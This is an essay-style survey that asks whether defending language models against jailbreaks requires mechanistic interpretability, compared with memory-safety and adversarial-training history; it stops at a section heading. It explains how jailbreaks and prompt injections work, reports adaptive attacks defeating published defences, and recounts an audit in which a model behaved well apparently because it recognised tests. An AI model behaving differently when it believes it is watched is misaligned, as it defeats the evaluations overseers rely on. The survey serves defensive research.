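# Does Robust Jailbreak Defence Require Mechanistic Understanding of the Model?

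## What the question means: jailbreaks, defences and kinds of understanding

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Companies that run chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to make a biological weapon, but people have found wordings that get past the refusals for as long as such models have been public. The companies then add defences, and attackers look for ways round them. Researchers disagree about whether this cycle can end without a better account of what happens inside the model. Some expect defences to keep failing until someone can explain, step by step, how a model comes to refuse or comply. Others think engineers can protect a system they understand only roughly, as software engineers do when they shield a program against bugs nobody has found.

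The field that looks for step-by-step accounts is called mechanistic interpretability. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as reverse engineering what a neural network has learned into "human-understandable algorithms and concepts".

### From text to activations to reply

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer updates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it and a fixed set of numbers called weights. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token at random according to these probabilities,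 adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a reply of three hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same for every user, while activations change with every prompt. Nobody designs a separate part of the model to handle refusals, which come from the same arithmetic as any other answer. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation and even change activations mid-computation, but the numbers have no labels explaining what they represent.

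### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, define a successful jailbreak formally. An attacker rewrites a harmful request P, which the model M would normally refuse, as T(P) and receives the reply R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automatic, finds that R fulfils the intent of P, so an agreeable but useless answer does not count. The judge compares R with P and never sees T(P), because rewriting can hide the intent.

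Most jailbreaks work only on a narrow range of requests. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks because someone attempting a long and difficult project needs answers to many questions.

Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent is violated. In a jailbreak the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the intent of the user. The difference matters for defence because a filter that looks for dangerous content will miss an injected instruction to do something ordinary, such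 as sending an email, that is harmful only because the user never asked for it.

### Where a defence can sit

Developers can train the model further on examples until it refuses more reliably. They can watch or alter activations while the model runs. They can screen the model's inputs and outputs with simple rules or with a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads a conversation and blocks harmful exchanges. They can also leave the model unchanged and restrict the system around it, for instance by limiting which files the model may open or which messages it may send. Xu and colleagues sort jailbreak defences by a similar scheme that also includes the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the developer puts before the user's text.

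Xu and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on further training has to repeat it for every new model, while defences that leave the weights unchanged often require extra work on every query instead.

The survey also separates defenders who see only a model's inputs and outputs from those with full access to its internals. A defence can change those internals without relying on any knowledge of how the model works. For example, further training can change billions of weights, but an optimisation algorithm picks the changes, and the engineers who run it may not know what any of them does.

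### What "robust" has to mean

A claim that a defence is robust means little unless it is reported with the attacker's access and effort, the attack success rate and the false positive rate.

Attackers' access to a model ranges from white-box, where they can see its weights and internal states, to black-box, where they see only its replies. With intermediate access, they also see the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. Someone who downloads a model has white-box access and can usually remove its filters entirely. A company's website gives users only black-box access, and the company can close their accounts.

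Effort covers attempts, computing time and skill. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a large computing budget on principle, because security researchers ask whether a defence holds, not how tedious it is to break. They accept that real security can depend on how much computation an attack requires, as it does in cryptography. But a defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors does not provide that kind of security.

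The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the blocked behaviour, but it can mislead on its own. Xu and colleagues note that an attack with a high rate may not reproduce from one run to the next, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and so need different repairs.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks. The attack success rate is almost useless without it, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and a hundred harmful ones a day. A filter that catches 99 of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones will block 10,000 harmless requests a day, so only about one in a hundred blocked requests will be harmful.

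A low attack success rate per attempt also gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and about a 99.3% chance in 500. To keep the overall chance to 1% over 500 attempts, the defence would have to hold the attacker's success rate to about one in 50,000 per attempt.

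The formula can overstate or understate the danger because it assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts are not. If the 1% average comes from one request in a hundred that always works and ninety-nine that never do, repeating any of the ninety-nine gains the attacker nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better on the four-hundredth attempt than on the first, so the formula's estimate is too low. The attacker's chances also fall if the company notices the first fifty failures and bans the account.

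Learning from refusals is a mild form of what security researchers call an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Many published evaluations have instead replayed a fixed list of old jailbreaks, which shows only that the defence stops attacks its designers could have looked up. When Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences adaptively, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Only adaptive tests therefore provide much evidence about robustness. A single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed one supports it only against attackers with no more skill or budget than the testers had.

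### Three degrees of knowledge

People who say that a defence "uses interpretability" can mean that it uses an internal signal, a causal component or a mechanistic explanation, which are very different things.

An internal signal is a pattern in a model's activations that a defender uses to predict harm without knowing why the pattern predicts it. The usual example is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Engineers record the activations for a set of harmful and harmless requests, fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups, and flag a new request when its sum crosses a threshold. The sum may track harmful intent, or it may equally track a topic or tone that happened to accompany harmful intent in the examples. The model also may not use that pattern when it produces its answer.

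A causal component is a direction or part of the model that changes the behaviour when altered. Finding one requires intervening on the model, not just observing it. The best-known example is the refusal direction, a particular combination of activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) uses it as an example of a claim about internals that yields a testable prediction: if refusal runs through a single direction, removing that direction should stop the model from refusing. A successful test shows that the direction matters, but not how a given request activates it or why some requests that should activate it don't.

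A mechanistic explanation is a step-by-step account of how the model's parts produce a behaviour, good enough to predict new cases. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei gives an example from research at Anthropic, which he heads. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal feature for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". This account predicts that if researchers replaced "Texas" with the feature for another state, the model would name that state's capital. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, includes in its definition of the field the requirement that explanations be causal and falsifiable. A comparable explanation of refusal would trace the path from the words of a request to the decision to refuse, and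 would predict which rewordings break that path.

Researchers can easily believe they have a mechanistic explanation of a model when they do not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard analysis of the time, found regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same weakness, because probes, sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a few active features, which people then try to interpret) and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that anyone understands the model. Adaptive attackers test an explanation more harshly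 than most laboratories do, because they look for the cases it gets wrong.

### Three senses of "necessary"

"Require" is also ambiguous. It could mean that understanding is necessary to lower risk in use, so that fewer harmful answers reach people who would act on them. A defence that can be beaten may still lower this risk by making attacks slow, expensive or easy to notice. A single working defence built without a mechanistic explanation would refute the claim that lowering risk requires one.

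A more demanding claim is that designers must understand the model to build a defence that stops attacks nobody had thought of at the time. The argument for understanding is stronger here, because a defence fitted to past examples may have learned only what those examples looked like, whereas someone who knows why jailbreaks work could in principle remove the cause. Tests with new and adaptive attacks can settle case by case whether that happens in practice.

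Finally, understanding might be necessary to guarantee that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. Nasr and colleagues describe the example of cryptography, where researchers define security against all possible attackers who meet some computational assumption, such as that their computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. No amount of testing can establish such a guarantee. It requires reasoning about the system itself, which might mean the model's internals but might also mean a restriction placed around the model.

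Understanding a model in any of these senses is not enough for a robust defence, because an engineer can know exactly why the model fails and still have no way to fix it that keeps the model useful.

### The positions

In his essay, Amodei makes the most hopeful case for explanation. He argues that although developers can put filters on a model, there are a huge number of ways to trick it, and the only way to discover a jailbreak at present is to find it by trial and error. If people could look inside the model, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks" and could also learn what dangerous knowledge it holds. He hopes for a kind of brain scan that would reveal a model's faults, including its weaknesses to jailbreaks, and says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

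The word "might" is an important qualification here. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, the chains by which features trigger one another, out of the millions Amodei expects. Amodei also concedes that there is a gap between having such a map and getting practical value from it. He pictures interpretability more as a check-up than as a barrier between attacker and model, and advises in a footnote against training production models directly on its results, because a model trained to produce healthy results would make the check-up worthless.

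Amodei's emphasis had shifted by January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "all models can be jailbroken". He described Anthropic's second line of defence against the risk of biological weapons, a classifier that blocks dangerous outputs and accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He valued interpretability chiefly for a different problem, working out what a model might do in situations nobody can test, though he mentioned that Anthropic had begun to use it to improve its safeguards. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) divided the work in much the same way, linking misuse to safeguards and how developers test them, and loss of control partly to how well people can look inside models.

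Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied to the first of these essays within weeks in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system like the weather or a brain, and that people who study such systems make more progress by starting with large-scale patterns than with the smallest parts. They also argue that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. An explanation that short leaves out rare and awkward cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This bears directly on jailbreaks, because attackers look for such cases.

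Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 DeepMind project in which researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in a single task, but their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would put the effort into representation engineering, which strengthens or suppresses patterns of activity spread over many neurons. "We do not need mechanistic understanding to make progress on safety," they write. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he has a stake in the comparison.

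Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is narrower than its title. They object to the demand for a complete account built up from neurons and circuits, but representation engineering still needs full access to a model's internals and, in the terms used above, uses internal signals and causal components. The comparison with weather even slightly weakens their case, because forecasters ignore individual molecules but depend on equations of fluid flow, which are higher-level explanations. A defender also may not need to compress the whole model, only the part of its behaviour that concerns refusal. It is unclear how far that helps, because to refuse well a model has to recognise harm in all its forms, which draws on a great deal of what it knows.

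The third position comes from people who had tried the ambitious programme. On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had turned from complete reverse engineering to what it called a pragmatic approach, which meant choosing a concrete safety task, trying the simplest method first, and judging the work by results on the task. The team was disappointed with progress towards complete reverse engineering, including its own. It had also expected classifiers built on interpretable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

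Their leading example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time in tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use, and subtracted that difference while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The method worked even though the researchers had a very incomplete idea of what was going on inside the model. The example is limited as evidence about jailbreaks, however, because nobody in the audit was trying to defeat the subtraction.

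In a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) added the qualification that sparse autoencoders do well when researchers do not know what they are looking for, but do worse than simple probes and steering when they do. A defender against jailbreaks is in both situations, knowing the forbidden subject in advance but not the next trick. In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust assurances some people want. The team as a whole still treats ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several.

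Some researchers are still making that bet. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposed as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the field had misread early evidence as showing hopeless tangles. If the hypothesis holds up, explanations will take much less work to obtain, which would weaken the complaint that explaining a single task takes months of labour. That alone would not show that a defence built on those explanations survives an attacker.

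Some of this disagreement comes from using "necessary" in different senses. Amodei hopes to block all jailbreaks, including unseen ones, which comes close to a guarantee. Hendrycks and Hiscott write about progress on safety, which a defence can make just by lowering risk, so they and Amodei could both be right. The remaining dispute is whether a signal or causal component found without a full explanation can hold up against attackers who know about it and adapt.

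The records of actual defences can settle this question, though arguments about complexity will not, if we ask the same things about each defence. What did its builders know about the model's internals, and did the defence use that knowledge? How well did it work when attackers adapted, and what access and how many attempts did they have? How much computing did it need, how many harmless requests did it refuse, and what abilities did the model lose?

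## Memory-corruption defences in software

Software engineers have spent more than thirty years protecting programs that nobody fully understands. They have kept good records of what worked against memory corruption, a flaw in which a program reads or writes memory that it should leave alone. Mainstream operating systems run to tens of millions of lines of code. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an article on reliable operating systems, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that such systems contain thousands of faults. Nobody knows where most of these faults are, yet at least one of these systems, Android, has become much safer.

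### How a buffer overflow works

A buffer is a fixed-size stretch of memory that a program reserves for data, such as 64 bytes for a user's name. C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, leave it to the programmer to check that the data fits. If a program copies 100 bytes into a 64-byte buffer without checking, the last 36 bytes overwrite whatever is stored after the buffer.

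Programs consist of functions, pieces of code that each do one job. When one function calls another, the processor records a return address, the point where it should resume once the called function finishes. It stores this address in a region of memory called the stack, often near the function's buffers. An attacker who sends input too long for a buffer can overwrite the return address, and the processor then resumes wherever the new value points. In the simplest attacks, it points to the attacker's own input, which the processor runs as if it were part of the program.

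Portland State University's course notes *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* trace the problem to two old design decisions. Computers store code and data in the same memory, originally without marking which was which, and C gives programmers control at the expense of safety. The same decisions allow several related flaws, such as using memory after the program has released it for reuse.

### Why no tool can check every program

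No tool can perfectly check every program for overflows before it runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run for ever. A perfect overflow checker would make this possible. Someone could take any program, make its own use of memory safe, and add a line at the end that overflows a buffer. The new program would overflow exactly when the original finishes, so the checker would reveal whether the original finishes. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly answer, for every program, a question about what the program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

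The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, checkers that reject all unsafe programs along with some safe ones, and languages whose rules exclude overflows. Engineers have used all three, but for years they mostly left the flaws in place and tried to make them harder to exploit.

### Making flaws harder to exploit

A stack canary is a random number stored between a function's buffers and its return address. The compiler adds a check that the number is unchanged before the function returns. An overflow that runs straight through memory to the return address overwrites the canary, so the check fails and the program stops. The inventors of canaries had to know how the stack is laid out and how an overflow reaches the return address, but not where any particular program's overflow was or whether it had one. Attackers get past canaries by using a second flaw to read the number,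 or by changing data they can reach without overwriting it.

Non-executable memory adds the missing distinction between code and data. The processor will not run anything in regions marked as data, so an attacker's input can no longer serve as code. The defence relies on ordinary programs rarely needing to run their own data. Attackers responded by redirecting the processor to useful fragments of code already in the program.

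An attacker has to know where code is in memory to reuse it in this way. Address randomisation therefore moves the stack, the shared libraries and other regions to random positions when a program starts, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. With n random bits there are 2ⁿ possible positions. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, calculated how many guesses an attacker needs on average. If the layout stays the same between guesses, the attacker can try each position once. Each is equally likely to be correct, so the average is (2ⁿ + 1)/2. If the system picks a new layout after every guess, each guess succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ and the average is 2ⁿ. Changing the layout after every guess therefore only about doubles the average number of guesses, the same gain as adding one random bit.

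In 2015, Linux randomised its memory layout with 8 bits on 32-bit PCs and 28 bits on 64-bit ones, according to *x86*, a kernel patch (dcashman, 2015). With 8 bits, an attacker needs an average of about 128 guesses against a fixed layout and 256 against a changing one. With 28 bits, the averages are about 134 million and 268 million. When Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server with 16 random bits, they succeeded in 216 seconds on average. At the same speed, an attack would take less than a second against 8 bits and about ten days against 28. Ten days is not long, but the attack would crash the server more than a hundred million times, so its operators would probably notice.

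These figures apply only if the attacker has to guess. Randomisation moves each library as a block, so a single leaked address reveals where the rest of the library is. Engineers can also weaken the defence by accident. According to a 2024 post on a security mailing list run by Openwall, a change to Linux appears to have cut the random bits for one very common library from about 29 to about 20, which makes guessing roughly 500 times easier.

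In *Eternal War in Memory* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues concluded from real attacks that every defence then in use could fail. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert described the same pattern in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (2026), and blamed it mostly on assumptions that stop holding when people use a defence somewhere new. In one case they cite, programmers had hardened a C program with checks on where it could jump, then rewrote parts of it in Rust, a safer language. Either measure alone blocks attacks that redirect a program's jumps, but the mixed program was still vulnerable to them.

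Jacobs and colleagues propose finding such gaps by mapping everything an attacker can do. Each point on the map is a capability, such as overwriting a return address, and each arrow is an action that leads from one capability to another. A defence removes some arrows. If a path to the attacker's goal remains, the defence has a gap, and its designers can find it before an attacker does.

### Limiting the damage and searching for flaws

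Engineers build sandboxes on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. They run risky code, such as the part of a browser that decodes images, in a separate process with few permissions. Google (2022), in a report on Android, explains that this helps because an attacker who can run code in a process gains access to everything that process can reach. To build a sandbox, engineers have to know what the code needs to do its job, but very little about how it might fail. Sandboxing uses extra memory and slows the software down. When Android's engineers wrote new short-range radio software in Rust, they felt safe running it inside an existing process, which saved several megabytes of memory.

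Fuzzing searches for the flaws themselves by running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and recording the ones that make it crash. Extra checks called sanitizers turn silent memory errors into crashes. The people running the fuzzer need a way to recognise failure, but not a theory of the program. In a later report on Android, Google (2024) points out that people still find vulnerabilities in extensively fuzzed code, so a clean result does not provide high assurance.

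### Preventing flaws in new code: Android

Memory-safe languages prevent most of these flaws from arising. Java checks at run time that each access stays inside its buffer. Rust does this too, and its compiler also rejects programs whose use of memory it cannot show to be safe. Rice's theorem permits this kind of checker, which rejects some safe programs along with the unsafe ones, so programmers sometimes have to rewrite harmless code. They can also mark a section of code as unsafe and take responsibility for some of the rules themselves, as they do in about 4% of Android's Rust code.

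Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. The two Google reports and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) report the results.

| Year | Share of Android vulnerabilities due to memory safety | Number of such vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
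| 2025 | below 20% | not reported |

Memory flaws became rare even though most of the code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that flaws have a half-life. People find and fix them over time, so most of the remaining ones are in new or recently changed code. Once programmers stop adding flaws, the old code gets safer without anyone rewriting it. If a flaw lasts λ years on average, the proportion of the original flaws left after t years is e^(−t/λ). Google used an average of 2.5 years in a simulation of the change, which means that five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Lifetimes from an independent study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4.

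Google warned in 2022 that this correlation did not prove that the new languages caused the fall. Over the same years, it had also added sanitizers, more fuzzing and a hardened memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs. Google's best argument for the languages' effect is that other projects had adopted those tools without seeing a similar change. That comparison is not a controlled experiment, but the decline has now continued for six years and closely tracks the change in the languages used for new code.

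Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw in about five million lines, and there has been less time to find flaws in that code. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but even a large error would leave a huge gap. The one flaw was an overflow in an unsafe passage, which the team caught before release. The hardened allocator would have stopped attackers from exploiting it, because it surrounds some blocks of memory with pages that the program is not allowed to access.

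The switch to Rust also had fewer drawbacks than the defences it partly replaced. Sandboxes and run-time checks slow programs down. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes. Engineers also had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size.

### Proving a whole program correct: seL4

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) instead proved an entire program correct. The program was a kernel, the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so any fault in it can undermine the rest of the system. They kept the kernel small by moving device drivers and most other services into ordinary programs outside it. That left 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions.

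The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract, the specification, says what each operation should do. The second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code itself. To show that a detailed description follows a more abstract one, the team defined a relation that pairs their states. They proved that whenever the two start in paired states, any step the detailed version can take has a matching step in the abstract version that leaves them in paired states again. Because this holds at every step, the C code never does anything the specification does not allow. The team wrote the proof by hand and checked it with the program Isabelle/HOL.

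Most of the effort in the harder stage went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. The team proved more than 150 of them, including that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. In their model, programs running on top of the kernel can do anything, whether "benign, buggy, or malicious". The proof therefore rules out buffer overflows in the verified code whatever those programs do, even if they use an attack nobody has thought of.

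Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Of those, 11 went into the proof itself and 9 into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Student projects and work on a second processor had exposed 16 defects in the code, and verification exposed another 144. Changes also take a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify.

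The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. It also left out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified. On some processors, the group has since removed the assumption about the compiler by checking the compiled code directly. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. One is that devices able to write directly to memory behave correctly. The proof that secrets stay secret does not cover timing channels, in which an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes.

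Experience since then has matched the proof closely. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, but small defects in every category of unverified code. Heiser adds that DARPA, the American defence research agency, invited people at a 2021 hacking conference to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and nobody succeeded.

Even so, Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the proof cannot show that the specification describes what users expect. The method is also hard to extend to larger programs. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and that a conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel like seL4. If the conventional kernel's specification were also a thousand times as large, the proof would take a million times the effort. Dividing the program into independent modules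 would help, but real modules depend on one another. The seL4 proofs have already grown to over a million lines and still cover only a single processor core. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026) note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that researchers still disagree considerably about how practical such proofs are.

### What the defenders understood

The seL4 team needed a complete account of one program. Nobody had such an account of Android, and Google's engineers did not need one, but they knew exactly how memory corruption works. Anyone who knows what a return address does can explain stack overflows in any C program. This explanation is mechanistic, but it explains a kind of attack rather than a particular program.

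The history of software defences therefore supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that security can improve without a complete account built from the smallest parts. It also partly supports Amodei's hope of blocking jailbreaks as a class, because canaries, non-executable memory and Rust's rules all came from precise knowledge of a mechanism. Sandboxing and fuzzing needed much less such knowledge, and they mostly limited the damage or found flaws one at a time.

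Researchers do not yet have a comparable explanation of jailbreaks. They know the rules of a language model exactly, down to every multiplication and addition. But a processor's rules cover the return addresses and jumps that an overflow abuses, while nothing in a model's arithmetic corresponds to an instruction or a refusal. For the same reason, nobody can yet map each step between a prompt and a harmful answer the way Jacobs and colleagues mapped memory attacks.

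### Does the comparison hold for language models?

Writing to the 65th byte of a 64-byte buffer is an error regardless of who the user is or what they want, and a computer can detect it. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer. A paragraph about a virus may be harmless in a biology lesson but dangerous as the last missing step in someone's plan. Red-teamers therefore have to judge replies, and can judge them wrongly, while a fuzzer can count crashes.

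Software defenders also lacked a full specification of what a program should do, and a memory-safe program can still send a patient's records to the wrong person. They made progress by choosing memory safety, a narrow property that they could define and that most serious attacks violated. In 2022 memory flaws made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones. The same approach could work for AI agents, since a computer can easily check a rule such as "send no email to an address the user did not supply". It helps much less with dangerous answers, because the danger depends on what the words mean.

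An engineer who finds a software bug can correct the faulty lines and add a test that fails if the bug comes back. A language model has no faulty lines to correct, and developers who train it to refuse one jailbreak change weights that it also uses for other answers. The fix may miss a reworded version of the same request or make the model refuse harmless requests.

This contrast is real, but it exaggerates how permanent software fixes are. The loss of random bits in Linux and the gap between Rust and hardened C both came from changes engineers made for other reasons. Google also found that fixing bugs one by one was not enough. A bigger problem is that Android became safer partly because its old code stayed in place while people removed the flaws, whereas AI companies regularly replace their models with newly trained ones. It is unclear how much of the security gained on one model carries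 over to the next.

A stack canary works in programs its inventors never saw because those programs all return from functions in much the same way. A jailbreak defence could generalise like that if different jailbreaks worked through a shared mechanism. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer may differ between kinds of jailbreak. Designers of address randomisation could calculate how many guesses an attacker would need, because the defence depends on a secret random number, whereas developers of a text filter usually have to estimate its strength by attacking it. The calculation was only partly reassuring because it did not cover leaks of that number, which software engineers learned about from attackers.

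In his 2024 essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier compared prompt injection to buffer overflows, SQL injection and other attacks in which a computer mistakes data for commands. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending a database its commands and data separately. Schneier doubted that anyone could make the same separation inside a language model, because much of its usefulness comes from letting the text it reads affect what it does. Engineers may still be able to make the separation in the software around the model, but that would not stop jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the harmful request comes from the user.

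Cheap AI agents that search code for flaws also change which software defences are worth having. Canaries and randomised memory layouts fail when an attacker finds a second flaw that leaks memory contents, so they lose value as such flaws become easier to find. Memory-safe languages keep more of their value because they leave fewer flaws to find. Software companies can run the same search on their own code before releasing it, and each fix leaves attackers one fewer flaw to use. AI developers can automate red-teaming in a similar way, but it is not clear that finding and blocking jailbreaks leaves fewer for the next attacker.

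## Adversarial training, from image classifiers to chat models

In adversarial training, engineers attack a model while training it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. They developed the method for image classifiers, where they could define an attack exactly, and later tried it on chat models. They need access to the weights but don't need to understand what the weights do. If the method also stopped attacks unlike those used in training, that would be strong evidence that robust defence does not require mechanistic understanding.

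### The worst allowed change to an image

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and assigns a probability to each of several labels, such as "cat" or "ship". Researchers reported in 2013 that they could make classifiers assign a high probability to a wrong label by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. The altered pictures became known as adversarial examples.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a single optimisation problem:

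min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an image and y is its correct label. D is the distribution the images come from, and E is the average over D. The perturbation δ is a list of numbers added to the pixel values, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The loss L is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner part selects the allowed perturbation that produces the highest loss on each image, and the outer part selects the weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss.

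The team applied this to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They let the attacker change each pixel value, which runs from 0 to 255, by up to 8. A training step on a picture of a frog starts by adding random noise within that limit. It then works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and moves the value by 2 in that direction. It does this seven times, keeping the total change to each value within 8. Finally, it adjusts the weights so the model gives "frog" a higher probability for the altered picture. The next time the picture comes up, the search starts again, because the new weights may have a different weak point.

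If the inner search always found the true worst case, a low loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation could fool the model on those images. A search of seven moves only approximates that worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran longer searches from 100,000 random starting points, which ended at very similar losses, and conjectured that no attack using the same kind of information would do much better. That is good evidence but not a proof, and proofs for images came from other methods, such as randomised smoothing.

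An ordinary network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly but only 3.5% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. But when the same network was trained against a weak attack that takes a single step, it resisted that attack 95.1% of the time and the stronger one 0.0% of the time.

They also looked inside a network they had trained on handwritten digits. Its first layer had learned to apply a threshold to the pixels, apparently tuned to the exact size of change used in training. They had built the defence without knowing this, but it helped them evaluate the defence. The threshold probably explained why robustness fell sharply for changes just larger than those used in training, and it suggested why one kind of attack had made the network look more robust than it was to changes measured in a different way.

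### Most rivals failed, and an explanation came later

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Attackers usually rely on the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the loss. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers designed attacks that got round this, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Mądry and colleagues' defence, one of the two that did not hide gradients, kept 47% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for it, though they noted that it gives only limited protection when the attacker's changes are measured differently.

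In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples exist because classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. They defined a feature f as a function that turns an image into a number. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each image. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, including those an attacker can reverse with a tiny change.

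In one experiment, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly so that a classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They built a whole training set this way, so the labels looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about cats. The idea also explains why a perturbation that fools one model often fools another, because both have learned similar patterns from similar data.

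In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by a robust network, and found that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust classifier. But they needed a network that had already been through adversarial training to make the pictures, so the explanation, which came two years after the defence, depended on it. The explanation also covers the data and the training objective rather than how a network works step by step, and Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples may have other causes.

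### What a decade of work on images achieved

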